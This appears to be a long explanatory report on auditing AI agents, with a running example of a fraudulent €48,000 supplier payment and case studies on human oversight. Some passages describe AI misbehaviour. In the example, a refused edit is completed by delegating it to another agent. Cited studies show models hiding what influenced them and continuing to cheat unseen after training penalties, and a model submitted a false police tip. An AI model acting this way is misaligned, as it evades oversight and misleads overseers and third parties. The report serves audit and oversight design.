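| 1. `invoke_agent accounts` | – | The whole run |
| 2. `retrieval` | 1 | The agent fetches the invoice, email and supplier file |
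| 3. `chat` | 1 | The model asks to edit the supplier file |
| 4. `execute_tool update_supplier` | 1 | The harness refuses |
| 5. `invoke_agent records` | 1 | The accounts agent hands the job over |
| 6. `execute_tool update_supplier` | 5 | The account number changes |
| 7. `chat` | 1 | The model proposes the payment |
| 8. `execute_tool pay_supplier` | 1 | The bank's system times out |
| 9. `execute_tool pay_supplier` | 1 | The payment goes through |

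Span 5 belongs to the accounts agent because that agent made the hand-off. A guide from the monitoring company Honeycomb advises that the calling agent should create the span for a hand-off, so that the request is recorded even if the other agent fails before it records anything. Honeycomb also advises giving each agent its own name, since its software labels a nameless agent's spans "Unknown".

Span 4 may be missing in practice, because software that records only tool executions will miss a call that the harness refuses before the tool's code starts. Kube Agentic Networking, a project for the Kubernetes cloud software, found no OpenTelemetry field for the result of a permission check and proposed adding two. One would record whether the check allowed or denied the action, and the other whether the check itself worked, so an investigator could tell a refusal from a check that crashed. The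 proposal would also create a span for each rule checked and pass the delegating user's identity from one service to the next.

The employee's approval has no span either, so it would appear in this trace only as a gap between spans 7 and 8. The conventions have no field for a human approval and no way to tie one to the action it permitted, as the newsletter of the software company TinyFish points out. A company can add its own fields, but other companies' tools won't recognise them.

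A bigger problem for auditors is what the software leaves out by default. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* covers the agent's name and version, the conversation, the data source, and the requested and responding models, but it makes the system prompt and the messages to and from the model opt-in. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* also makes the arguments and results of tool calls opt-in. Unless somebody changes the settings, span 9 would show that the agent called `pay_supplier` and how long the call took, but not the payee, the amount or the account number.

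This is sensible because the content is often sensitive and bulky, and the engineers who watch for slow responses do not need to read a supplier's bank details. For live systems with sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content elsewhere under separate access controls and putting a reference to it in the span. This suits an audit trail well, as long as the company keeps the content and the span for the same length of time. The company should also check whether its logging tools shorten messages, which the conventions allow. It should also check whether it keeps only a sample of its traces, as many companies do to save money, because the trace of a disputed payment could be among those discarded.

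The conventions are also unfinished. The project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026 and no longer maintains the old page (OpenTelemetry, *Moved*). *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the new repository still had no official release on 21 August. Field names have already changed. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists the changes by version, including one that replaced `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`. An auditor who searched several years of logs for only one of those names would miss part of the record, so each trace should record which version of the conventions it follows.

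### Five dimensions of auditability

A trace can contain every span and still not support an audit's verdict. Nian and colleagues work backwards from the verdict, which they write as five items, V = (s, c, ν, r, σ), where s is the action, c its context, ν whether the action complied with a stated policy, r the component or chain responsible, and σ the protection on the record. Each item requires one dimension of auditability, and each dimension has two metrics.

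| Dimension | Auditor's question | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | *Action coverage rate*: share of relevant actions with any entry. *Record fidelity*: average share of the necessary fields that those entries preserve |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | *Lifecycle phase coverage*: share of the run's phases in the record. *Gap burden*: total length of the missing phases, in steps or time |
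| Policy checkability | Did it comply? | *Structural policy decidability rate*: share of policies the record can settle. *Audit detection latency*: time from a breach until the record can reveal it |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | *Attribution completeness*: share of actions with a full chain back to whoever started them. *Attribution chain depth*: average length of chain recovered |
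| Evidence integrity | Can the evidence be trusted? | *Integrity strength*: from 0 (no protection) to 3 (signed entries). *Verification cost*: time needed to check the whole record |

The metrics come in pairs because one metric alone can miss a failure. Suppose an investigator needs five fields to reconstruct a payment: the tool, the time, the payee, the amount and the account number. A trace with OpenTelemetry's default settings logs every payment, so its action coverage rate for payments is a perfect 1. But each entry includes only the tool and the time, so its record fidelity is 2/5. Similarly, a record that covers 90% of a run's phases might be missing one step or a thousand, and only the gap burden would show which.

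Attribution covers the whole chain of delegation. For the change to the supplier file, a person set the task, the accounts agent delegated to the records agent, and the records agent made the change. If the log identifies only the records agent, the change does not count towards attribution completeness.

On this definition, a run is auditable if seven of the ten metrics meet thresholds that the organisation sets. The other three (detection latency, chain depth and verification cost) describe how slow or laborious an audit would be. Nian and colleagues give no guidance on where to set the thresholds, and they acknowledge having no formal proof that five dimensions are enough.

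Several of the metrics compare the record with what really happened, which investigators usually don't know. For example, they can't tell from the log alone what share of the agent's actions it missed. The metrics are therefore most useful before deployment, when a company can observe an agent's test run by other means and check how much of it the log captured.

### When one missing field makes a policy undecidable

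Policy checkability rests on the proposition from Nian and colleagues that one missing field can make a rule impossible to check. By definition, a record can settle a rule only if its relevant entries together contain every field the rule requires. When a rule can't be checked, the verdict is ⊥ (undecidable) rather than "comply" or "violate".

Suppose a company requires prior approval for payments above €10,000. To check compliance, an auditor needs the amount, the time of payment, the time of approval and something that ties the approval to that particular payment. Say a €48,000 payment left at 10:02:31. If the approval entry is timed at 10:02:29, the payment complied. If it is timed at 10:05:00, the approval came too late and the payment broke the rule. If approval entries have no time field, the auditor can't tell whether the approval came before or after the payment.

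The omission affects every payment above €10,000. The missing fact can be recovered afterwards only if another source holds it. The bank could supply the amount, but probably nobody outside the company knows when the employee clicked. With OpenTelemetry's default settings, the amount would be missing too, so the trace alone wouldn't show which payments the rule covered.

Nian and colleagues call this "not a deep result", and as stated it is a little too strict. For a payment of €800, the amount alone shows that the rule did not apply, but under their definition the case would still be undecidable if the approval time were missing. It makes more sense to ask which fields each case needs.

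The proposition also covers only structural policies, which are rules that a computer can check from recorded fields. If an agent split the invoice into five payments of €9,600, each payment would comply with the €10,000 rule, and a check of a perfect record would find no violation. A person would have to judge whether the agent had evaded the rule's purpose, and could notice this only if all five payments were in the record.

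### How much do existing systems record?

Nobody has measured auditability across real agent systems. The closest Nian and colleagues come is scanning six open-source agent projects, including the coding agents OpenHands and SWE-agent, for security flaws with a scanner that checks code without running it. The scanner reported 617 findings and rated 269 of them critical. Nearly two-thirds concerned tools that accept whatever the model writes without checking it.

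The paper presents these security findings only as a proxy, arguing that a system without basic security is unlikely to produce trustworthy records. That seems reasonable for a missing identity check, because an entry is weak evidence if any program could have written it under another's name. It is less convincing for unchecked inputs, since a system can run a dangerous command and still log it accurately. The raw count should also be treated with caution, because only 134 of the findings were in the tool's highest confidence tier. When the group used a later version of the tool on OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant, automated sorting dismissed 615 of the 680 initial findings as likely false alarms.

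The paper has better evidence that fuller records are practical. Aegis, the group's tool for intercepting calls, stores each call's full arguments and output, and distinguishes allowed, blocked, pending and approved calls. It stopped all 48 attacks in a hand-picked set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. In the accounts run, it would have preserved the refusal that an ordinary trace might miss. But it records the immediate actor more reliably than the chain of agents behind it, so it might not show who had asked the records agent to make the edit.

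The group also tested what an investigator can recover when the logs are gone. Their method uses a secret key to slightly adjust each agent's choice of words in a pattern. An auditor with the keys can then use these patterns to estimate which agent wrote each part of a finished document. With four to six agents, the method attributed about 82% to 87% of tokens (words or parts of words) correctly. In a harder test with all agent identifiers removed, agent-level attribution fell to between 21% and 24%, compared with 0% to 4% for other methods. Guessing at random among four to six agents would be right 17% to 25% of the time, so the result is impressive only if the measure is stricter than simple accuracy, which the other methods' very low scores suggest it is.

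The method can attribute text to an agent, but not actions. It might show which agent drafted the payment summary, but not which one changed the account number. It also works only if the company built the patterns in beforehand. All three experiments used the group's own tools, and the paper does not demonstrate a complete audit of any deployed system.

Public descriptions of agents also provide indirect evidence. Shi and DiFranzo audited 63 documents, 40 of which clearly described tool use, and looked for accounts of what happens after a mistake. Only two documents clearly described recovery, meaning a way to undo or repair an action's effects. Retrying a failed task did not count because it does not repair those effects. Only one document clearly described contestability, meaning a way for people to challenge an action and have someone review it, and that was a paper on AI design in general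 rather than on a working agent.

Most of the other documents covered recovery and contestability only vaguely. The audit rated recovery as partly visible in 38 documents and contestability in 28, often because the text mentioned rollback or feedback without explaining what a person could undo or who would respond.

These counts do not show how common such controls are, because the sample was not representative. One person did the main coding, and Shi and DiFranzo report no check by an independent second coder. Of the 63 documents, 46 were research papers, and a paper that introduces a test for web-browsing agents has little reason to discuss refunds. The audit still suggests that developers have paid much more attention to recording what agents do than to documenting how anyone would correct it. That is a good reason to save information such as an old account number before an agent overwrites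 it.

### Why running the agent again may not help

Gaps in the record would matter less if investigators could rerun the agent under the same conditions, but sometimes they can't recreate those conditions. The supplier file has changed, the email may be gone, and the provider may have updated or retired the model. Investigators also need to give the agent saved tool results instead of live connections, or it might make the €48,000 payment again.

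The same model can respond differently to the same context. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the software usually picks among the likely ones at random. Developers can often set a seed, a number that fixes the random choices, but OpenTelemetry describes requests with the same seed as only "more likely to return same result".

Turning off the randomness doesn't guarantee that rerunning a model will reproduce its output either. Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab sent one model the same question 1,000 times, with the software set to always pick the most probable token, and got 80 different answers (*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 2025). All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 continued one way and eight another. The answers varied because servers process requests in batches whose size depends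 on how busy they are. The batch size changes the order in which the computer adds numbers, which changes the rounding, and a tiny difference can change which of two close candidates is most probable. When the researchers rewrote the calculations to give the same result for any batch size, all 1,000 answers matched, though the model ran more slowly.

Exact replay is therefore possible for someone who controls the servers and has prepared for it, but a company that rents its model over the internet usually does not control the servers. Small differences also matter more for an agent than for a chatbot, because one changed word can lead to a different search, a different document and a different payment.

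Re-running the model can still help investigators judge whether cutting the note about telephoning the supplier was likely to have mattered. They could give the model the saved context 200 times, with and without the note, and count how often it proposes the payment. Only the original record, however, can show what the agent did on the day.

### Stated reasons and actual reasons

The transcript may also contain the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts, but some providers give companies only a summary. Tracing does not recover the missing reasoning. Wang notes that OpenTelemetry's agent spans do not expose a model's private reasoning. Greptime lists a count of reasoning tokens among the additions in version 1.41, but this shows only the amount of reasoning.

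Where the text is available, it is good evidence of the reason the model stated, but it does not prove that the reason produced the action. For example, the accounts agent might have written, "The supplier has confirmed the new account, so the file needs updating," but updated the file for a different reason.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested whether a model's written reasoning mentions what influenced its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint to the answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one option. When a model switched to the hinted answer, which showed that the hint had influenced it, they checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average and DeepSeek R1 39%. An investigator who relied on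 the written reasoning would have missed the hint's influence in most of these cases.

The hints were artificial, and a model could answer many of the questions without much reasoning. Chains of thought may be more reliable when a task is too hard to do without writing out the steps. Both models date from early 2025, so the percentages may not hold for current models.

The model's written reasoning is still worth keeping. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) studied a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks and sometimes wrote openly that it planned to do so. A second model caught much more of the cheating when it could read this reasoning than when it saw only the actions. But when the researchers penalised the model in training for writing such thoughts, it learned to go on cheating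 without mentioning it. The value of a chain of thought as evidence therefore depends partly on how the developer trained the model, which the company using it may not know.

An admission in the chain of thought is a strong lead, but finding none is only weak evidence that nothing was wrong. Investigators can also check what the model wrote against the rest of the action record. If the accounts agent wrote that the supplier had confirmed the new account, but the only confirmation in the saved context is the suspicious email itself, then the stated reason was unfounded, whether or not it was the agent's real reason.

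## How can a record show what the human knew?

People leave much less of a record than agents do. The employee who approved the €48,000 payment left no chain of thought or transcript, only a click after four seconds. If the payment turns out to be fraudulent, somebody at the company will probably say that the employee "had the information", which could mean four different things.

| What "had the information" could mean | In the supplier payment | Evidence |
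|---|---|---|
| It existed in the system | The supplier file contained the new account number and the date of the change | Databases, logs and saved documents |
| The screen displayed it | The screen showed the name and amount, but not the change | A saved copy of the screen |
| The person attended to it | The employee may have looked only at the amount | Clicks, scrolling, gaze, video and remarks made at the time |
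| The person understood it | Even an employee who noticed a new account might not have thought of fraud | Inference from the other evidence and from what the person did and said |

Investigators can often prove what a system contained and what a screen displayed. Attention is harder to prove, because it leaves traces only when the person moves, speaks or sits in front of a camera. No device records understanding, so two employees can have identical records even if only one of them understood what they were approving. A person's next action is often the best clue to what they understood. For example, an employee who rings the supplier to check the account has almost certainly understood the risk.

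### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the US Navy cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The crew had mistaken the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter. They were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and the captain decided to fire less than four minutes after first hearing that the aircraft might be a threat.

The ship's computers recorded radar and other data on magnetic tape. According to the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), the tapes showed the airliner climbing steadily until the first missile hit it at 13,500 feet. Yet in the last 20 to 30 seconds before the captain's decision, the ship's tactical information coordinator reported over an internal voice circuit that the aircraft was descending, as an attacker might. Three other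 crew members supported his report, though it is not clear that they reached that view independently.

The correct altitude was in the system, and the coordinator's own console should have displayed it. But the large screens in front of the captain could not show altitude, and he had his set to follow the gunboats. He did not normally read the small text display on his console. He relied on his air-defence officer, who sat beside him and passed on the reports of a descent without checking his own display. Someone who had only the tapes might conclude that the captain knew the aircraft was climbing, when a trusted colleague had just told him it was descending.

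The investigators reconstructed what many operators did at their consoles. They could not do so for the people closest to the decision (the captain, the air-defence officer and the tactical action officer), because nobody could extract data from the system that ran the displays.

The tapes could also make the crew's mistakes look worse than they were. The identification supervisor had reported a military transponder code associated with Iranian F-14s, while the tapes showed only a civilian code from the airliner. He probably did see the military code. For almost 90 seconds he had left a separate device aimed at the airfield at Bandar Abbas while the airliner flew away, so the device may have picked up a military aircraft on the ground. Its readings did not always reach the main system, so the tapes may not have captured the code. The supervisor's error was to connect the code with the wrong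 aircraft, but someone who checked only the tapes might have concluded that he had imagined it.

Memory was even less reliable. Several crew members recalled that the airliner was at between 7,000 and 8,000 feet around the time of the launch, when it was at nearly 13,000. One supervisor's figure of 7,800 feet was a real altitude, but from 33 seconds after the missile struck, as the aircraft fell towards the sea. The same figure, with the word "descending", appeared in a report that the ship sent later that day. Anyone who relied on testimony and that report would have found several sources agreeing on the wrong altitude for the launch.

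None of this explains why the coordinator reported a descent, and the tapes fit all three of the explanations proposed. A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist pointed to "scenario fulfillment", in which he was convinced that he was watching an attack and may have unconsciously distorted the numbers to match. The US Department of Defense report also allows for two simpler explanations: he may have read out the shrinking range and others took it for altitude, or he may have mixed up the two numbers himself.

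Senior officers who reviewed the same evidence disagreed about whether the false report mattered. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought it "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it unlikely to have settled the issue. An officer had also jumped up and said that the aircraft was possibly a commercial airliner, and the captain had raised his hand in acknowledgement. That gesture is good evidence that he heard the warning, but it does not show how seriously he took it.

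### Knight Capital, 2012

Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 because of about 45 minutes of unintended trading. A technician had not copied new software to one of the eight servers that routed the firm's orders, so an old function called Power Peg remained there. When the market opened, the old code kept sending orders that the firm had already filled.

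Knight's own systems had produced evidence of the fault before the market opened at 9:30 a.m. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), between about 8:01 and the opening an internal system emailed a group of staff 97 error messages that referred to the order router and to "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not review them. Nobody used them to diagnose the problem after the opening either.

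A mail server's log could prove that all 97 emails reached the right inboxes, but not that anyone opened them. Even someone who read one might not have recognised the problem. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003, so an employee who knew its history could have found "Power Peg disabled" reassuring. The SEC reasonably calls the messages a "potential opportunity" to find the fault before trading began, but they look much more alarming to a reader who already knows about the eighth server.

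After the opening, senior staff saw on the firm's risk monitor that a large position was building up in an account with a $2 million limit. But the monitor did not display limits, so staff had to know them already. It also lagged when trading was heavy, and the account held positions from several sources, which made it hard to tell where a position had come from.

While searching for the cause, Knight's staff removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working. That activated Power Peg on those servers too and made the problem worse. This mistake is better evidence of what they believed than a log of their screens would be, because nobody who understood the fault would have removed the new software.

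According to NYU Law's *Knight Capital Americas LLC*, Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings. The charges were against the firm for weak controls, not against the people who had received the emails.

### Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The car was driving itself. Its operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was there to watch the road and take over if necessary.

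The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) uses unusually good data to give a timeline of what the car's software registered. The software detected the pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, 5.6 seconds before impact but classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, never as a pedestrian. It recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it to then wait one second, without alerting the operator, in case of a false alarm. The first warning sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, more than five seconds after the software first detected an object ahead.

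Vasquez did not need the car to tell her, however, because she could have seen the road for herself. To find out where she was looking, the investigators combined three records:

- **Video.** A camera facing her showed that she spent 34% of the time that the car was moving looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. Her last downward look began six seconds before impact and lasted about five.
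- **Phone records.** The camera could not see her phone. Records from a streaming service showed that her account played a television show continuously from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m., which covered the whole trip.
- **Tablet data.** Uber supplied a video of everything that the car's control tablet had displayed and everything that she had done on it. She had not touched it in the last 19 minutes.

Before investigators had the phone records, Vasquez told them that she had been monitoring the self-driving system's interface and that neither of her phones was in use, according to the NTSB's preliminary report. Taken together, the records contradict her account, though each is incomplete. The video shows which direction she was looking but not what she was looking at, and the streaming records don't show whether she was watching a show or only listening to it. The tablet data show that she didn't touch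 the tablet, but she could have glanced at it. The NTSB concluded that her phone had distracted her visually, which is by far the most likely explanation but is an inference.

The NTSB found that she looked up about one second before impact, but the police put it at 0.5 seconds, according to *Arizona Uber Driver Was Streaming ‘The Voice’ on Hulu* (Sperling, 2018). At around 40 mph, the car would have covered nine metres in the half-second between the two estimates.

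The video of the road was misleading because it could make a viewer think that no driver could have stopped. It shows Herzberg emerging from near-darkness only about two seconds before the collision, but NTSB investigators who visited the site at the same time of night could see much better than the video suggested. In a police test, an officer driving the car slowly could make out a stand-in with a bicycle from 637 feet (194 metres) away. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond. Insurance Journal's *No Criminal Liability for Uber in Fatal 2018 Arizona Self-Driving Car Crash* (2019) quotes a prosecutor's view that the footage "likely does not accurately depict the events that occurred".

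People can misreport their own attention without lying. Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022) describes another Uber operator, Adam Caplinger, who reported himself for taking a photograph at a red light. His managers then showed him video of himself still typing on his phone after the car had started moving, which he did not remember doing.

The legal consequences fell mainly on Vasquez. The Yavapai County Attorney (2019) took over the decision on charges because the local prosecutor's office had previously worked with Uber, and found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company (quoted in Wamsley, *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car*). Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family (*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, a law journal article). Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the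 lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation (Newsday, *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car*, 2023).

The NTSB, which does not assign legal blame, found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road. It also criticised Uber's risk assessment, its oversight of operators and its failure to guard against automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a system that usually works. The camera that recorded her glances had been available to Uber all along, but Wired reports that her supervisor told investigators he had never reviewed video of her at work.

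### Judging a decision after the outcome

Anyone who reviews such a case knows how it ended, and that knowledge changes how the evidence looks. Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once it has happened. Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). He gave students the same short account of a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, with four possible outcomes. He told one group nothing about the result and told each of the other four groups that a different outcome had occurred. All the students then estimated how likely each outcome had been.

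Students who did not know the result gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who believed that the British had won gave it 57%. Believing that the Gurkhas had won raised the average estimate for a Gurkha victory from 21% to 38%. When Fischhoff asked people in a further experiment to answer as if they did not know what had happened, they still rated the reported outcome as more likely. So telling an investigator to ignore the fraud is unlikely to be enough.

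Outcome bias is the separate problem of judging the quality of a decision by its result, even when nobody disputes the odds. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), Jonathan Baron and John Hershey described a doctor who decides to operate on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. Participants rated the doctor's thinking as worse when the patient died than when he survived, though the doctor had known the same things in both versions. When asked, participants generally said that outcomes should not count in such ratings.

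Both biases would work against the accounts employee. A reviewer who knows about the fraud will probably think that the new account number stood out more than it did, and will judge a four-second approval more harshly than the hundreds of similar approvals that caused no trouble. The company could give a reviewer the saved screens from ten approvals, including the disputed one, without saying which payment went wrong. The reviewer would then have to judge each decision on what the employee could see at the time.

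### Reconstructing the situation

The safety researcher Sidney Dekker developed a five-step method for avoiding hindsight in accident investigations, which he set out in *The Field Guide to Human Error Investigations* (2002). The investigator lists the events in order, in the language of the people involved, and divides them into episodes. For each episode, the investigator works out how the situation looked and how it was changing, and then what the people were trying to do, what they were paying attention to and what they knew. The investigator brings in general concepts such as complacency only in the last step.

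The sequence matters because an investigator who starts from the accident tends to pick out the few facts that pointed towards it. Those facts then look like a series of obvious warnings, even though the people involved came across them one at a time, among many others. The order on the Knight case, for example, lists 97 emails but not what else was in the recipients' inboxes that morning.

Dekker also distinguishes data availability from data observability. Data are available if somebody can show that they were physically present in the situation. They are observable only if the people there could have noticed them, given the design of the equipment and their other tasks. On the Vincennes, the altitude was available at the air-defence officer's console. It is harder to say how observable it was, because he was also handling radio reports on the air and surface battles.

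An investigator using this method on the supplier payment would begin with the start of the employee's shift. Suppose the employee had 60 payments to approve before a bank deadline at 10:30, had already approved 41, and had never seen a fraudulent one. The screen opened at 10:02:25, and the employee clicked to approve the payment at 10:02:29. The employee could have seen the change of account by opening a link labelled "Supplier details", but opening it for every payment would have meant missing the deadline. These facts make the click look much less careless and suggest that the deadline needs fixing.

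A reasonable objection to this approach is that it can explain why somebody did something but doesn't show whether they should have known better. Almost any action makes sense to the person taking it, including streaming a television show on a dull route that the car has driven dozens of times without trouble. Judging the action requires a separate standard, such as a rule against using phones. The method also depends on facts about workload and goals that logs rarely contain. Investigators have to get these from interviews, which are prone to the same memory problems as the Vincennes crew's accounts.

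### Recording an AI approval

The information record should include the approval screen as the employee saw it. New aircraft designs have to preserve their cockpit displays in a similar way. It is safer to save an image of the visible part of the page, both when it opens and when the employee clicks, than to store only the data and rebuild the screen later. The layout may have changed by then, and the server's data doesn't show whether a narrow window cut off the account number. The record should also include searchable text and the version of the layout.

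A saved screen does not prove that the employee looked at it. It may not even match what they saw, since another window could have covered half of it. The dark road video from Tempe shows that a recording can differ in important ways from a person's view.

The record also needs the agent's summary beside the action the harness will carry out. Suppose the agent describes a payment as "Routine invoice from a regular supplier", but the tool call contains an account number the company has never paid before. If the company saves only the tool call, the employee appears to have approved an obviously suspicious payment, while if it saves only the summary, the payment looks harmless. With both, an investigator can see that the summary didn't mention the account was new.

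Showing the employee both would be better still. The harness can take the payee, amount and account number directly from the tool call and compare them with earlier payments, so that notice of a change doesn't depend on what the agent writes. The captain of the Vincennes had to rely on a spoken summary because his large screens didn't show the aircraft's altitude, and the investigation recommended redesigning them to show it. Even with the facts side by side, though, the record can't prove that the employee compared them.

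Software can easily log which links the employee opened, how far they scrolled and which fields were visible at each moment. These logs are strong evidence of what the employee did not read on the screen. If the account number was visible only behind a link they never opened, they did not read it there, though a colleague or the supplier might have told them about it. An opened link is weaker evidence that they read the page, since people skim.

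If an approval window was open only briefly, the reviewer can't have done some kinds of checking, such as reading a long contract. A longer time proves little, because the reviewer may have studied the material carefully or taken a break. The log should at least distinguish the time when the window was active from the time when it was merely open.

None of these records captures what the employee learned away from the screen. A short optional note can help, though if the company makes it compulsory, most employees will soon just type "OK". A note such as "Confirmed new account by phone with the supplier, 09:50" is probably the best evidence of the employee's understanding that an approval can include, because the employee wrote it before anyone knew the outcome and someone can check it against the phone records.

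Eye tracking would show more directly whether the employee looked at the account number, but looking at something does not guarantee noticing it. In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again* (2013), Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for nodules and inserted a picture of a gorilla, many times the size of a typical nodule, into one set. Twenty did not report the gorilla, although eye tracking showed that most of them had looked straight at it. An investigator with only the gaze data would have wrongly concluded that they had noticed it.

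Eye trackers and cameras also collect far more than an investigator needs. They can reveal tiredness, signs of illness and distraction throughout the working day, and a camera in a home office may film the employee's family. As with cockpit cameras, the recordings could be used in disciplinary cases. The company could reduce the intrusion by storing only which fields the employee looked at, deleting the images immediately and allowing access only for serious incidents, but employees would have to trust it to keep to those limits.

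The intrusion of filming employees' eyes is easier to justify in a test car, where their whole job is to watch the road and a few seconds of inattention can kill somebody. For invoices, a clear notice that the bank account has changed would cost much less and would probably prevent more fraud.

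## What counts as authorisation, and how can it be recorded?

The employee's click at 10:02:29 shows that somebody accepted something. To decide whether the click authorised the payment, an investigator needs an approval record with the elements in this table.

| Element | In the supplier payment | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| An identified person | The employee, using a login that nobody else shares | Any of several people could have clicked |
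| Authority | A company rule that lets this employee release up to €50,000 alone | A trainee's approval looks the same as the finance director's |
| The exact action | Payee, amount, currency, account number and invoice | Nobody can tell whether the approval covered the new account |
| Limits | One payment, for this invoice only | The agent could use the approval again |
| Time | 10:02:29, two seconds before the payment left | An approval added afterwards looks genuine |
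| Expiry | 10:30 the same morning | The agent could pay weeks later, when the facts have changed |
| Revocation | A way to withdraw the approval, and the time of any withdrawal | A payment made after a withdrawal looks authorised |

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that every consequential decision about AI needs an identifiable owner, and that a committee, a function or a job title does not count. This covers the standing instructions that agents carry out, and the record should exist before anyone acts on the decision. The paper focuses mainly on the companies that build the most advanced AI, but its argument also applies to an accounts department, where "Approved by Finance" would leave the investigator with nobody to ask about the new account. European trading reports accept an algorithm's code in the decision-maker field, so they would not meet this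 standard by themselves.

The record should state the approver's authority at the time of approval. People change jobs and companies change spending limits, so someone who looks up the approver's limit a year later may find the wrong one.

### One payment, a standing rule or a general instruction

An employee can approve a single payment, or a company can give an agent permission in advance to make payments. The broader that permission is, the less it shows about any particular payment.

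Suppose the finance director had instead signed a standing permission on 1 March that let the accounts agent pay existing suppliers up to €50,000 per invoice until 30 June. No employee would have looked at the €48,000 payment. An auditor could still check it against the permission, and it would pass because the supplier was an existing one, even though the bank account was new. If the director had limited payments to accounts that had been on file for at least 30 days, the harness could have stopped this one. The director should answer for the wording of the permission, but made no judgement about this invoice.

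A standing permission needs tighter limits than a single approval because it can go wrong many times before anyone notices. A cap on each invoice does not limit the total, so the director should also cap what the agent can pay each supplier in a week.

*Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes PunkGo, software that enforces permissions of this kind. An agent can change something only if a rule allows it. A person can issue a temporary "envelope" that lists the actions and targets open to the agent and sets a budget. The person can also require some kinds of action to wait for human approval. An envelope can include only permissions that its issuer holds. An agent can pass work to another agent, but only within what remains of its own envelope. Requests for approval use up some of the budget, which discourages an agent from repeatedly testing the limits. The budget measures computing effort,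 though, so a company would need a separate limit in euros.

Withdrawing a standing permission may not take effect at once. Agents usually carry their permission as an access token, which is data that software presents to a service to gain access. Many services accept a token until it expires, without checking whether the permission still stands. If the director cancelled the permission at 10:00 but the agent's token lasted until 11:00, a payment at 10:02:31 could still go through. Short-lived tokens reduce this gap, but the record still needs both the time of the cancellation and the time when the payment software stopped accepting the token.

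Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that an agent may still be following an instruction whose author has since left or changed jobs. Expiry dates also help with this, because somebody who still works at the organisation has to decide whether to renew the instruction.

A general instruction, such as "keep our suppliers paid on time", is even weaker evidence of authorisation. The agent infers that it may pay invoices, and perhaps that it may update bank details, since a payment to a closed account would arrive late. No person made that inference, even if it is sensible. The approval record should include the exact instruction, who gave it and when, and a note that the permission was inferred. If the software fills in "approved by" with the name of whoever typed the instruction, the log will show a decision that this person never made.

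### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several cases in which the company's Claude models took unintended actions on real websites. One of the four categories of cases is submitting a sensitive form when the model should not have.

In the best-known case, Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page described an unsolved murder and had a police form for tips. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes what the model entered, including a claim to have seen "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page gave no description of the killer. The model left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form.

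Anthropic had forbidden the model to open or log in to accounts, buy anything, give out personal data or make destructive submissions, but its instructions "did not rule out form submissions". An auditor would find it hard to say whether the model's false murder tip broke these rules. The tip is arguably destructive, because detectives could waste days on it or suspect an innocent person. But it doesn't delete anything or damage a website, which may be all the instruction was meant to prevent. Anthropic thinks the model appeared to be producing example content rather than trying to mislead anyone. That helps in understanding the model, but a detective who believed the tip would have been misled regardless of the model's intent.

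A list of prohibitions will nearly always leave something out. If Anthropic had instead listed what the model could do, such as reading pages, following links and filling in forms without sending them, the submission would have been a clear breach, and the harness could have blocked it. Such a list would also rule out many harmless features that work by submitting a form, including some search boxes, but that seems acceptable for an agent visiting random websites.

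According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the same report covers a model that submitted forms on another government website instead of stopping before submission. If that model was instructed to stop there, an auditor could compare the instruction with the action. The Philadelphia case calls for better instructions, but a model that ignores a clear limit needs better training or a harness that enforces the limit.

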